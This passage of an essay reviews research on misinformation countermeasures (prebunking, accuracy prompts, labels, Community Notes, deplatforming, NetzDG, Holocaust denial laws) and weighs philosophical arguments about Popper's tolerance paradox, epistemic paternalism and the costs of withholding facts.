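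*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of method as the earlier reanalysis to 33 experiments with 37,025 people and reached the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious in general. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis, which used far fewer studies.

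The larger analysis is good evidence that prebunking does not simply make people more distrustful, but weaker evidence that it helps them recognise falsehoods, because most earlier experiments, as Pennycook and colleagues point out, used made-up posts that were neither true nor false. People can learn to spot the manipulative posts in such a test without getting better at spotting false news.

In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked 749 Americans to rate real true claims and AI-written false ones on a seven-point scale. Some participants first learned about 13 groups of persuasion strategies common in misinformation, with a reminder that using one does not make a claim false. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than among people who got no lesson, a difference that was not statistically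 significant. The gain was 0.42 points for unfamiliar claims and almost zero for familiar ones. The lesson did not change belief in the true claims.

That pattern suggests prebunking is more useful to new parents than to Jane Novax, who first heard the claim about vaccines and autism years ago.

### Reminders to think about accuracy

Accuracy prompts remind people to consider whether a post is true, based on the idea that people often share posts without doing so. Pennycook and Rand's *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* pooled 20 of their own group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that the prompts improved the quality of the news people chose to share. But in most experiments of this kind, participants only say what they would share, and they know they are taking part in research.

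*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two trials of what people actually shared. In the first, researchers at Meta randomly assigned 33 million Facebook users to see either ordinary advertisements or a few reminders about accuracy over three weeks. Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, a reminder reduced the chance of sharing any in the next hour by 2.6%, from about 219 to 213 in every 10,000 people. The reminders did not significantly change how many other posts they shared. Over the full three weeks, the researchers detected no effect on misinformation sharing.

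In the second trial, Twitter users saw about three reminders a day for at least eight days. Active users who had shared misinformation before the trial became 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share low-quality content. Frequent reminders seem to have a small effect while they continue. This could still matter on a website with billions of users, because reminders are cheap and nobody has to decide which posts are false.

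Accuracy prompts remind people to consider whether a post is true before sharing it. They reduce how often people carelessly expose others to false claims, but they should not affect people who sincerely believe what they share. Someone who believes a false post about vaccines will judge it accurate when prompted, and the prompt gives her no reason to change her mind.

### Warning labels

Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments in which 14,133 people saw true and false news posts with or without fact-checkers' warning labels. On average, labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. If 40 people in 100 would have believed a false headline without a label, a 27.6% reduction would leave about 29 who believed it.

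Even among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, labels reduced belief in the labelled posts by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%, so distrust weakens a label's effect but doesn't eliminate it. Some of these people may also have avoided sharing labelled posts because it would be embarrassing.

In these experiments, most of the false posts had labels. Real websites cannot keep up with what people post. Lin and Pennycook cite an estimate that Facebook users posted 1.7 million items a minute in 2022. If a website labels only a few of its false posts, readers may assume that fact-checkers have approved the rest.

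Reduced circulation, in which a website shows a post to fewer people, is the next step up in severity. Lin and Pennycook consider both this and labelling largely effective once someone has identified a post as false, and cite Facebook's own data on sharing. Reduced circulation is hard for outsiders to study because they usually cannot see whom a website has shown a post to.

### Notes written by other users

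X, formerly Twitter, relies on users to write corrections, called Community Notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) describes how these notes are written and selected. Volunteers write a note about a post they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate it. X estimates each rater's outlook from past ratings and publishes a note only if people with opposing outlooks find it helpful. A note that is popular with only one side can therefore stay hidden, even if it has more supporters than a note that is published.

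The University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* summarises an analysis of more than 431 million reposts of 237,180 posts. Once a fact-checking note appeared on a misleading post, it reduced the post's later spread by 61.2% on average and made the author 94.3% more likely to delete it. The University of Rochester reports a smaller difference in deletions, with authors 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one with a note that only volunteers could see.

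But most notes appear late or never. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research that found an average delay of about 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. If a note then cuts the remaining spread by 61%, the post's total audience falls by only about 12%. They also cite a finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never had one published. Averaged over all posts with a proposed note, the audience falls by about 1%.

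That is a rough estimate, because the figures come from different samples and some count reposts while others count views. But it is consistent with research cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) that found no significant reduction in engagement with misinformation after X introduced notes site-wide.

Notes are also slow to correct health claims. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examines about 30,000 notes on health and finds a median of 10.4 hours between a misleading post and its first note, then another 7.2 hours before volunteers reach a verdict. About 88% of the notes never received enough ratings for a verdict. Delays can be longer in an emergency. ISD, a group that studies extremism and disinformation, sampled widely shared false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024. Only 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

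Notes may be least likely to appear on the false claims that most need them. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) reports that posts that are harder to check are less likely to receive a published note. Mohammadi and colleagues add that the rule requiring agreement between opposing sides works worst on the most divisive subjects. One report they cite found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared. X could not simply drop the rule to publish more notes, because it is supposed to prevent one political side from using notes against the other.

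X also withdraws some notes after publishing them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that the number of ratings rose by 17% when a note was first published if the note stayed up, but by 90% if it was later withdrawn. Publication seems to attract new raters, who may upset the earlier agreement.

A fact-checking note does not seem to change the later behavior of the user it corrects. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares 29,049 posts that received published notes with 28,886 similar posts whose notes stayed hidden. Over the following four weeks, users in the two groups posted about equally often. However, Mohammadi and colleagues cite increases of 13% in anger and 16% in moral outrage in the replies to a post after a note appears.

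These studies mainly measure what people post and share. A reader who sees a note may doubt the claim, as people do after reading other fact-checks, or may just decide that sharing the post would look foolish.

### Removing accounts

After Donald Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter closed about 70,000 accounts that had been spreading misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., 2024) tracked more than 500,000 active users before and after the closures. Less misinformation circulated afterwards. For example, the number of these users who shared QAnon material dropped from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks.

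Twitter closed the accounts within days of the riot, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate. Some people may have stopped sharing such material because the violence shocked them, and others may have left Twitter in protest. The study is good evidence that exposure on Twitter fell, but it does not show how much the closures contributed. It did not test whether anyone stopped believing that the 2020 election had been stolen.

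People who lose their accounts can move to other sites. Tech Policy Press describes the earlier research on account removals as contradictory, but reports evidence that removals can reduce online harm even when people move. In 2020, Reddit restricted The_Donald, a large forum for Trump supporters, and its members then moved to their own website. Fewer people posted there, but the posts showed more signs of hostility.

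If a removed account with 100,000 followers moves to a smaller website and 10,000 follow it there, the other 90,000 see less of its material. The 10,000 are probably its most committed followers, and they now have fewer critics around them. Sunstein and Vermeule's account of how small groups become more extreme would apply to them. Removals could therefore reduce the number of believers while making the remaining ones harder to reach, and the total harm would depend on what the remaining believers did.

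### Fining platforms that leave hateful posts up

Germany went further in 2017 with the Network Enforcement Act, known as NetzDG. It required large social media companies to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and allowed fines of up to €50 million. The law applied only to posts that were already illegal, such as incitement to hatred, and did not cover false claims in general.

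*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) examines whether removing posts prevents violence, which most research on moderation cannot do. It compares places where many people were exposed to far-right social media with places where few were, before and after Germany's NetzDG law. Suppose attacks on refugees fell by 32% where exposure was high and by 30% where it was low. The 30% fall might have happened anyway, since fewer refugees were arriving by then, but the paper would attribute the extra two points to the law.

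They found that the law reduced anti-refugee hate crime by about 1% more for each additional standard deviation of a town's exposure to far-right social media. This estimate assumes that, without the law, attacks would have followed the same trend in towns with more and less exposure. If attacks would have fallen faster anyway in the towns with more far-right users, the estimate is too high.

In an earlier version of the paper, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2023) also reported that far-right users' tweets about refugees became 4% less toxic. People used the moderated websites more after the law, so there is no sign that users left in large numbers.

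This is rare evidence that a restriction reduced harm, although the effect was small, and it does not show that anyone became less hostile to refugees. *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (Müller and Schwarz, 2025) suggests that the law disrupted the process by which hatred leads to violence. A man who hates refugees may be less likely to attack them if he cannot find others online to encourage him, even if he hates them just as much.

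The researchers differ slightly in how much they emphasize the drawbacks of moderation. Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán argue in *Moderating Without Censuring* that moderation can reduce hate without harming public debate. Müller and Schwarz acknowledge that deleting posts may distort online speech, and suggest using AI to soften hateful language instead. This would keep an opinion in circulation but change its author's wording.

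### Blocking a whole website

On 29 September 2014, during pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government blocked Instagram in mainland China. Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, studied how its users responded. Many were used to looking at Instagram every day, so they installed a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around such blocks. The VPN also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, most of which China had blocked for years and which they had shown little interest in before.

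When China blocked Instagram, 53% of its active users there kept using it, according to Lantern, a website that summarises research on censorship. One VPN rose from 1,229th to 6th among iPhone downloads in China in a day, and the number of new Twitter accounts from China increased by more than 600%. Most of the new Twitter users were not interested in politics and first followed entertainment or sports accounts, but within two days they were discussing Hong Kong as often as China's established Twitter users.

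China's block on Instagram cut off nearly half of the app's users there, but gave many of the others access to more than they had before. It backfired because it was sudden and affected something people used every day. The Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for evading censorship, says that China's system of blocks works most of the time. People rarely take the trouble to reach a website they have never used.

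The same reasoning suggests that suddenly closing Jane's favourite parenting group could be worse than never recommending it to new members. She and her friends would look for another place to meet, where they might find more extreme material. A mother who had never heard of the group would have no reason to look for it.

### Bans on Holocaust denial

Laws against Holocaust denial are the clearest case of democracies punishing people for a false claim about history. They prohibit public statements, not private belief. In Germany, publicly approving of, denying or playing down the Nazi genocide in a way likely to disturb public peace carries a sentence of up to five years in prison. France's Gayssot Act of 1990 prohibits publicly contesting the crimes against humanity defined at the Nuremberg trials. Britain has no specific ban, and the United States has no such law because its constitution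 protects this kind of speech.

No study appears to have isolated the effect of Holocaust denial bans on belief, and doing so would be difficult. Countries with such bans often have a history of Nazi rule or collaboration, and they also teach the Holocaust in schools, build memorials and commemorate the victims. If fewer people deny the Holocaust in Germany than in a country without a ban, any of these could be the reason.

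A ban can also change what people tell pollsters. Suppose 4% of people in a country deny the Holocaust, and half of them hide this from interviewers once denial becomes a crime. The recorded figure falls to 2% even though nobody has changed their mind.

Researchers have the best chance of measuring a ban's effect in a country that ran good surveys before introducing it. Sweden, where surveys had found a small rise in Holocaust denial, explicitly criminalised it in 2024. But so few Swedes deny the Holocaust that the surveys would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 2%, researchers would need to survey almost 4,000 people before the ban and as many after it, while many national polls interview about 1,000. Researchers would also need a similar country without a ban, in case denial was declining everywhere.

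Laws against Holocaust denial probably reduce exposure to it, since publishers and broadcasters avoid material that could lead to prosecution. They may also spare survivors and their families from hearing public denials, a benefit that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. But trials attract attention. When Austria imprisoned the British writer David Irving for Holocaust denial in 2006, newspapers around the world reported the case. The claims that these laws prevent people from denying the Holocaust and that they create martyrs are both plausible, but proving either would require better data.

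### What the rules are now

The European Union's Digital Services Act largely replaced NetzDG in 2024. It requires the biggest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, public health and other interests, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It does not make false statements illegal, so a platform can choose how to reduce the risk from a false vaccine claim, for example by labelling or demoting it. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges and a lack of transparency, not for particular false posts.

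Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to deal with illegal content, but not to remove lawful misinformation aimed at adults. It also made it a crime to send a message the sender knows is false, intending to cause more than trivial harm. Someone who spreads false claims about vaccines but believes them would not be guilty of this offence.

In the United States, the First Amendment protects most false statements from government punishment. The Supreme Court also indicated in 2024 that a platform's choices about which posts to show are generally its own protected speech. The government therefore has little power to make a platform remove vaccine misinformation or leave it up.

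The big American platforms have moved towards milder measures. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States. That September, YouTube said it would let back some people it had banned for misinformation about COVID-19 or elections. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites Meta's March 2025 announcement that it was testing community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and a March 2026 assessment of its plans to expand them. If Meta's volunteers are as slow as those on X, most false posts about vaccines will have no note when most of their readers see them.

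## When protection is justified

Even a restriction that works needs a justification, because it takes something away from speakers and their potential listeners. Germany's law on hateful posts seems to have slightly reduced attacks on refugees, but a critic could accept that and still oppose the law. Defenders of protection offer two justifications: it keeps people safe from believers who might harm them, and it is good for the believers themselves.

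### Popper's conditions

The best-known argument for defending others comes from Karl Popper, a philosopher of Jewish origin who left Vienna in 1937 and wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in New Zealand. He made the argument in a note to one chapter, which *Karl Popper on the Paradoxes of Tolerance and Democracy* (1945) reprints. It runs roughly like this:

1. If a tolerant society extends unlimited tolerance to the intolerant and does not defend itself, they will destroy it.
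2. A tolerant society is entitled to defend itself.
3. Argument and public opinion may not be enough, because some movements refuse to argue.
4. So a tolerant society should claim the right to suppress intolerant movements, if necessary by force.

Popper distinguished having the right to suppress intolerant philosophies from using it. He thought suppression "would certainly be most unwise" as long as people can answer such a philosophy with argument and public opinion can keep it in check. He wanted to keep the right because the leaders of a movement may begin by denouncing all argument, forbid their followers to listen to it on the grounds that it is deceptive, and teach them to answer it with "their fists or pistols".

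Jane Novax's friends partly fit this description. They may tell one another that vaccine studies are fake and not worth reading, which comes close to forbidding argument. But they do not attack doctors, and most people who hear them are still free to hear the other side, so Popper's note does not justify silencing them.

Karl Popper compared the problem of tolerating the intolerant with two others. Complete freedom would leave a bully free to enslave the meek, and a majority could vote to be ruled by a tyrant. He proposed to solve all three with a government that tolerates everyone willing to tolerate others and is accountable to the public.

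### Broad and narrow readings

Popper ends the note more sweepingly than he begins it. He writes that any movement preaching intolerance places itself outside the law, and that incitement to intolerance and persecution should be a crime, like incitement to murder. Quoted alone, these lines can make him seem to advocate broad censorship. Open Inquiry's *The Limits of Toleration* points out that a cartoon that made the argument famous online leaves out the two sentences containing his conditions.

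In *Yes, You Do Have to Tolerate the Intolerant*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk collects examples of the broad reading: German writers who want to outlaw the Alternative for Germany party, a Brazilian magazine that called for criminal penalties for Holocaust denial, and a British columnist who applied the argument to fundamentalist Islam. They all treat a hostile opinion as enough to justify suppression.

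Mounk separates people who use or threaten violence from people who hold or express contempt for a group. No society can let the first kind ignore its laws. He thinks citizens may criticise the second kind, refuse to invite them home, and pass laws against discrimination in business, but may not censor or imprison them for their views.

Popper's later writings mostly support this narrow reading. In a 1981 essay quoted in Open Inquiry, he said that intolerant groups should be free to publish their theories as long as they present them as rational proposals, but that the duty to tolerate them ends when they begin to act violently. Ten years earlier, he had told the biochemist Jacques Monod that people must tolerate even "what we regard as a basically dangerous lie".

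Even the narrow reading must allow a society to act before violence begins. Popper wanted to punish incitement, and he wrote in the same 1981 essay that a society must not tolerate a threat of intolerance once it becomes serious. On this view, a man should be free to deny the Holocaust in a pamphlet, but not to urge his readers to drive their Jewish neighbours out of town.

Mounk also notes that fifty years ago large majorities of Americans thought gay sex and interracial marriage immoral, and that most now accept both, although American law allows a great deal of hateful speech. This shows that tolerance can grow without censorship. But free speech may not have caused the growth, since he reports similar changes in Western Europe, where hate speech laws are stricter.

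Someone still has to judge whether Popper's conditions are met. A court can examine speeches, weapons and attacks to decide whether a movement teaches violence. It is harder to predict whether argument and public opinion will hold the movement in check, and a government that fears losing power has a motive to predict that they won't. Mounk worries mainly that the people who decide whom to silence are nearly always the powerful. He adds that the Weimar Republic had wide powers of censorship, though it is often cited as a democracy that tolerated the Nazis for too long.

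Popper shared this concern. In the same chapter he argued that people should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers can do little damage, rather than ask who should rule. By that standard, an independent court that hears the accused and publishes its reasons is better suited than a minister to judge whether Popper's conditions are met.

### Harm without violence

A belief can endanger other people without making anyone violent. Jane's unvaccinated son could infect his newborn cousin, who is too young for the vaccine. The argument for defending others can cover such cases, but it needs different premises:

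1. Acting on the belief seriously endangers people who have not accepted the risk.
2. Argument will not change enough minds before the harm occurs.
3. The proposed measure would prevent a worthwhile part of the harm.
4. The measure would do less harm than it prevents, and no milder measure would work as well.

This argument most strongly supports measures aimed at conduct. Jane's brother can keep his baby away from her son, and a school can require vaccination, without restricting what Jane may say. Her posts endanger the baby less directly, because they do harm only if other parents read them, believe them and skip a vaccine. Someone could answer her at each of those steps, so premise 2 is harder to establish for a restriction on speech.

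The argument also holds when the belief is rational. If a clinic mixes up a boy's records, his mother may reasonably believe he has had his measles vaccine when he hasn't, and he can still spread the disease. To protect other children, his school needs to know whether he is vaccinated, however reasonable her belief is.

### Protecting people from their own mistakes

The second justification is epistemic paternalism. The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the term in a 1991 paper on how American courts handle evidence. A judge may keep true and relevant facts from a jury, such as a defendant's past crimes, because jurors would give them too much weight. Goldman said that such rules protect jurors from their own "folly", as parents keep dangerous toys from children (quoted in Pritchard, 2013, *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*).

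People can judge better with less evidence, as a calculation shows. Suppose jurors are 50% confident that a man committed a burglary, and then learn that he has a previous conviction. If a guilty man is twice as likely as an innocent one to have such a conviction, their confidence should rise to 67%.

| What the jurors hear | How much weight they give it | Confidence in his guilt | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
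| Nothing about the conviction | None | 50% | 17 points too low |
| The conviction | Ten times as probable if he is guilty | 91% | 24 points too high |
| The conviction | Three times as probable if he is guilty | 75% | 8 points too high |

Hiding the conviction makes jurors more accurate if they would greatly overrate it, but less accurate if they would overrate it only a little. So the judge has to know roughly how biased people are about this kind of evidence, not just that they are biased.

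Goldman's other examples come from ordinary life. Jackson's *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?* describes several, including rules against deceptive advertising and health lessons that do not give drug dealers equal time. Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Authority* adds a health department that makes doctors use statistical models for diagnosis, to stop them from overrating their own judgement.

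The doctors illustrate why paternalists do more than offer people help. In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) argues that people overestimate how well they reason, so they assume that advice and reasoning aids are for everyone else. The doctors who would benefit most from the model may therefore be the least willing to use it.

Put together, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

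1. People make predictable mistakes with some kinds of evidence.
2. They overestimate their own reasoning, so they will not accept enough help voluntarily.
3. Someone else can identify an interference that would make their beliefs more accurate.
4. The gain in accuracy is sometimes worth the loss of freedom.
5. So it is sometimes right to interfere with people's inquiry without their consent, for the sake of their own beliefs.

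Courts are a weaker example of this than they seem. Pritchard notes, as Goldman did, that an accurate verdict mainly benefits the defendant, not the juror. Jackson thinks a judge who found that false beliefs led to fairer verdicts would no longer have a reason to keep jurors' beliefs accurate. Much of the case for hiding a past conviction from jurors therefore rests on protecting other people, and it would hold even if jurors' beliefs had no value in themselves.

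In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock argues that paternalists face a dilemma in explaining why accurate beliefs justify interference. If accurate beliefs matter because they make people's lives go better, the same reasoning would sometimes favour false ones. A government could exaggerate the dangers of drugs to deter people from using them, or a doctor could pass off a sugar pill as medicine. If accurate beliefs matter for their own sake, it is hard to see why that value would outweigh a competent adult's wish to inquire in her own way.

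A paternalist could answer that people usually need true beliefs to reach their own goals, whatever those are. Jane wants a healthy son, so a true belief about vaccines would help her achieve that. This is a good reply to the second half of the dilemma, but it does not answer the first, since a false belief could also get her son vaccinated.

### Leaving out a true fact

*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) gives an example in which nobody lies. Anna wants to persuade Bob that her strong pro-choice view of abortion is right. She knows facts about foetal development that would make him hesitate. She thinks he would be wrong to hesitate, so she avoids mentioning them.

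Anna gives Bob good reasons for a conclusion she sincerely believes, but she controls which reasons he sees, and he has no particular cause to expect that she is doing so. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. Bob agreed to a discussion but not to her selecting the reasons, a method that would stop working if she admitted to it. She also treats his judgement as something to work around, and he may make choices in his own life based on what she let him see.

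The objection does not apply to everyone who leaves something out. A doctor with ten minutes has to choose the most important points, and a salesman's customers know he will praise his own product. Jurors also know more than Bob does, because courts tell them the law excludes some kinds of evidence. The jury is therefore a poor model for a health agency that hides an awkward study and lets the public think it has seen everything.

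A paternalist can reply that autonomy matters but can be outweighed, and that a person fooled by a fraudster is not governing her own life very well either. This reply supports removing the fraudster's lies more than it supports hiding true facts. Concealment is also risky in practice. Jane's brother could use the list of side effects in the MMR leaflet to weaken her belief in a cover-up only because the manufacturer had printed it. If she learned that an agency had hidden the risk of fever seizures from parents for their own good, she would have her first solid evidence that officials conceal the harms of vaccines.

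### Better beliefs and the same bad habits

An interference may make someone's beliefs more accurate without making her better at forming them. In *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?*, Fratantonio imagines a girl called Jenny who believes whatever she reads, including fantasy novels about unicorns. Her parents take away all her books except the history books. She then reads that the Second World War ended in 1945 and believes it, on good evidence.

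Fratantonio grants that Jenny may now know when the war ended. But she is as gullible as before, and will believe in unicorns again as soon as she finds a novel at a friend's house. By the same reasoning, a website that removes every false post about vaccines may protect a mother while she uses it, but gives her no practice at judging posts on the next website.

This objection is more about what removal cannot do than about whether it is wrong. Removal does not teach people to judge claims, but it may protect them from serious harm before they learn. Where there is time for people to learn, the objection does favour teaching and prebunking over removal, since these try to change how people judge claims.

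The philosopher Daniella Meehan extends the objection to nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, such as putting fruit at eye level in a canteen. She argues that nudging people towards better beliefs only hides their bad habits, as bubble wrap protects a vase without making it less fragile. She also expects people who are nudged a great deal to become lazy thinkers. Fratantonio finds these claims hard to reconcile, because if nudges cannot improve people's habits, it is unclear how they could worsen them. Whether a nudge has lasting effects is a question for experiments, and one study Fratantonio cites suggests that it depends on the behaviour.

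### What hiding one fact does to other beliefs

Withholding a fact because it misleads people about one question may deprive them of what they need to answer another. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi calls this damage an epistemic spillover, by analogy with a factory that satisfies its customers while its waste poisons a river.

In his example, Mustard knows that Wadsworth, who was running an insurance fraud, murdered Green. He wants Peacock to believe it too, but he thinks she is prejudiced against Green's former wife, Scarlett. So he does not mention that someone saw Scarlett leaving the house that evening. Peacock concludes that Wadsworth did it.

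But unlike Mustard, Peacock knows that Scarlett works for an insurance company and has gambling debts. If Peacock had also known about the sighting, she would have realised that Scarlett was in on the fraud, so Mustard has given her one true belief but kept her from forming another.

The same could happen with vaccines. Suppose an agency stops telling parents about the risk of fever seizures after the MMR vaccine because it thinks they will overreact. A boy then has one about a week after his vaccination. If his mother had known about the risk, she would have realised what was probably happening and that it seldom does lasting harm. Instead she thinks he has epilepsy, or that the frightening stories she saw online were true. The agency hid the risk so that she would keep believing, correctly, that the vaccine is safe, but this left her with a false belief about her son's health that may make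 her think the vaccine is unsafe.

Joshi concludes that a paternalist must know the subject and also a great deal about what the audience already believes, which differs from person to person. He cites research suggesting that people who try hardest to persuade others about politics are especially likely to misjudge what their opponents think. Public questions also span different fields, so an expert on infection who hides a finding cannot foresee its effects on beliefs about schools or the economy without making judgements outside her expertise.

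Hiding a fact could also have good side effects. Joshi replies that people usually interpret evidence correctly, so hiding some of it will do more harm than good on average. He accepts exceptions for mathematics teachers, who know their subject and roughly what their pupils know, and for criminal trials, where a side effect on jurors' other beliefs matters much less than the verdict.

His argument is strongest against hiding true facts and much weaker against removing invented claims. It also leaves the agency a better option, which is to tell parents about the seizures and add that researchers have counted them and still recommend the vaccine. Parents then know about the seizures and have a reason not to overrate them.

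### Whether a nudge gives a reason

Many critics object that nudges seem to work without giving people reasons. Levy replies that good nudges do give reasons, and that a default is an implicit recommendation. When an employer enrols new staff in a pension unless they opt out, the staff reasonably take this as a sign that someone competent thinks the pension is a sensible choice. If the default were to save 98% of a $60,000 salary, they would decide that whoever wrote the contract was incompetent.

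Levy uses the same idea to defend doctors whom other researchers had called irrational. In one study, 54% of lung specialists chose to order a scan for a patient. Others read the same case but learned that a colleague had already ordered the scan, and 71% of them let it go ahead. The fact that another doctor thought the scan worthwhile is a reason to keep it when the case is close, even though the colleague's decision adds no new information about the patient's lungs.

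A doctor who speaks as if a child's vaccination is settled may therefore be giving the parent a reason to vaccinate, namely that doctors recommend it. The parent can accept or reject that recommendation, as she could if the doctor had stated it openly.

However, a recommendation is only as reliable as the person making it. Levy admits that the order of names on a ballot acts as a recommendation, even though it usually has nothing to do with the quality of the candidates. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well while being nudged, but adds that this ability lets a designer rely on them to steer themselves towards the designer's goals. For example, a pension provider can put its most profitable plan at the top of the list instead of the one that is best for customers.

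Levy's reply also applies only to nudges, such as defaults, which add a recommendation to what people know. It does not justify the kind of paternalism that Joshi and Breakey attack, which withholds information from people, for example by hiding a study.

Levy thinks that cleaning up misleading signs of expertise will almost certainly require some coercion by governments or other sufficiently powerful institutions. One of his targets is fake scientific journals that print almost anything for a fee. He suggests that universities refuse to pay these journals and give researchers no credit for publishing in them. He is more hopeful about rules that scientists impose on themselves than about rules from politicians. Finding out whether a journal really checks its papers doesn't require deciding whether vaccines cause autism.

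### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

Both justifications depend on how often the person applying the measure judges correctly. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 claims and removes those she thinks are false. She judges 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false claims correctly.

| False claims among the 1,000 | Falsehoods removed | Truths removed | Falsehoods removed for each truth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
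| 900 | 810 | 10 | 81 |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 9 |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 1 |

Her skill is the same in each row, but about one removal in 80 is a mistake in the first row, one in ten in the second and one in two in the third. If she judges a claim correctly with probability *a*, and a fraction *f* of the claims are false, the number of falsehoods she removes for each truth is [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × [*f*/(1 − *f*)].

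The removals do more harm than good if losing a truth is more than this ratio times as bad as leaving a falsehood in place. The ratio is 81 with 900 false claims and nine with 500. If the reviewer were right only 70% of the time, as she might be on a question that experts still dispute, the ratio with 500 false claims would fall to about 2.3.

The damage she does therefore depends on which claims reach her. If she examines every post on a website, most will probably be true, so she will do a lot of damage. A larger share should be false if she examines only posts that readers have reported, but that protection disappears if campaigners learn to report accurate posts they dislike.

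The table also does not show how her mistakes are distributed. If they are scattered at random, every true idea loses about a tenth of its posts, and readers can still find the rest. But suppose the 1,000 claims are split evenly among ten subjects, and she is always right about nine and always wrong about the tenth. She is still right 90% of the time, but on the tenth subject she removes every true claim and approves every false one. A reviewer who sincerely adopted the CDC's present position on autism could make this mistake with accurate posts about vaccines.

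### Mistakes that hide themselves

If the reviewer wrongly leaves up a falsehood, anyone who knows better can reply to it, and she can see the reply and change her mind. A truth that she wrongly removes is harder to recover, because the people who might have recognised it never see it. Others who were about to say the same thing may keep quiet. After a while the reviewer notices that hardly anyone disagrees with her and takes this as a sign that she was right. Mill made the same point about authorities who rely on an opinion that nobody is free to challenge.

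Some measures hide more than others when they are applied by mistake. Readers can still see a wrongly labelled post and disagree with the label, but a legal ban applies to every website at once, so whoever decides on it must be much more reliable. A public record of removals and a right of appeal also make mistakes easier to find, though someone other than the original decision-maker has to hear the appeal.

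Some harms from false beliefs are irreversible, so waiting for certainty before intervening can be more dangerous than acting without it. For example, a child may die of measles before doctors persuade her parents to vaccinate her.

Suppose that during a measles outbreak a post warns that a local clinic is using a contaminated batch of vaccine. Officials think the warning is 90% likely to be false, and need two weeks to test the batch. If the post is false and stays up, enough parents will avoid the clinic for four children to catch measles. If it is true and officials hide it, ten children will fall ill from the vaccine. Leaving the post up would lead to an expected 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 illnesses, and hiding it would lead to 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the illnesses are equally serious, officials who wanted only to prevent illness would hide the post for two weeks.

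If the contaminated batch would harm 40 children instead of ten, hiding the post would lead to an expected four illnesses, and officials should leave it up even though it is probably false. Switching to another batch until the results arrive might be better than either hiding the post or leaving it up. Urgency is a reason to act before anyone is certain, but not always a reason to restrict speech.

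Urgency also justifies only a temporary restriction. Once the test results are in, the reason for hiding the post is gone, whatever the results. A restriction that expires unless someone renews it with fresh evidence gives people a regular chance to discover a mistake.

### Who should decide

Croce notes that philosophers have written surprisingly little about who may act as an epistemic paternalist. Goldman said the paternalist has to be an expert, which is necessary but not enough. An immunologist can say whether the evidence links vaccines to autism, but that doesn't make her an expert on how much freedom parents should give up, or on whether removing posts will make them more suspicious.

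Expertise also does not make a person impartial. A health minister who has promoted a vaccine may be embarrassed by a true report of its side effects, and a website's owner may lose advertisers over such a report. It helps to have different people make different decisions. Scientists can assess the claim, elected lawmakers can set the general rule in advance, and courts can decide whether a particular restriction follows it. Each of them could be wrong, but none of them could both declare a claim false and punish people for making it.

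This arrangement is slow, so it suits legal penalties better than labels. For a label, it may be enough to show readers who applied it and why. Whoever chooses the rule should also assume that her opponents will one day apply it. A rule against inciting violence would remain fairly safe in their hands, and much safer than a rule against "dangerous misinformation", because they would still need evidence of incitement.

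### Where each case is strongest

The case for protection is strongest when a belief leads to serious harm that comes quickly, cannot be undone and falls on people who never accepted the risk. The person judging the belief must also usually be right about claims of that kind, and the protective measure must be easy to reverse if that person is wrong. The clearest case is a movement whose leaders teach followers to use pistols against critics, because a court can establish what the leaders teach without deciding whether their other beliefs are true.

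The case for relying on argument is strongest when many of the disputed claims may turn out to be true, the people deciding what to ban stand to gain from the ban, and a mistaken ban would be hard to detect. It is also stronger when the harm is slow, because there is time to answer the claim, and when the harm falls mainly on adults who hold the belief themselves. Most of these conditions hold when a government wants to silence critics of its own vaccine programme, even if nearly all the critics are wrong.

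When the aim is a believer's own good, giving information or advice is easier to justify than withholding facts. A school can teach students how researchers test vaccines, and a doctor can plainly recommend a vaccine, without hiding anything. Withholding facts is defensible mainly when the people affected know the rule for doing so, the setting is as narrow as a court trial, and whoever withholds the facts knows how those people would misread them.

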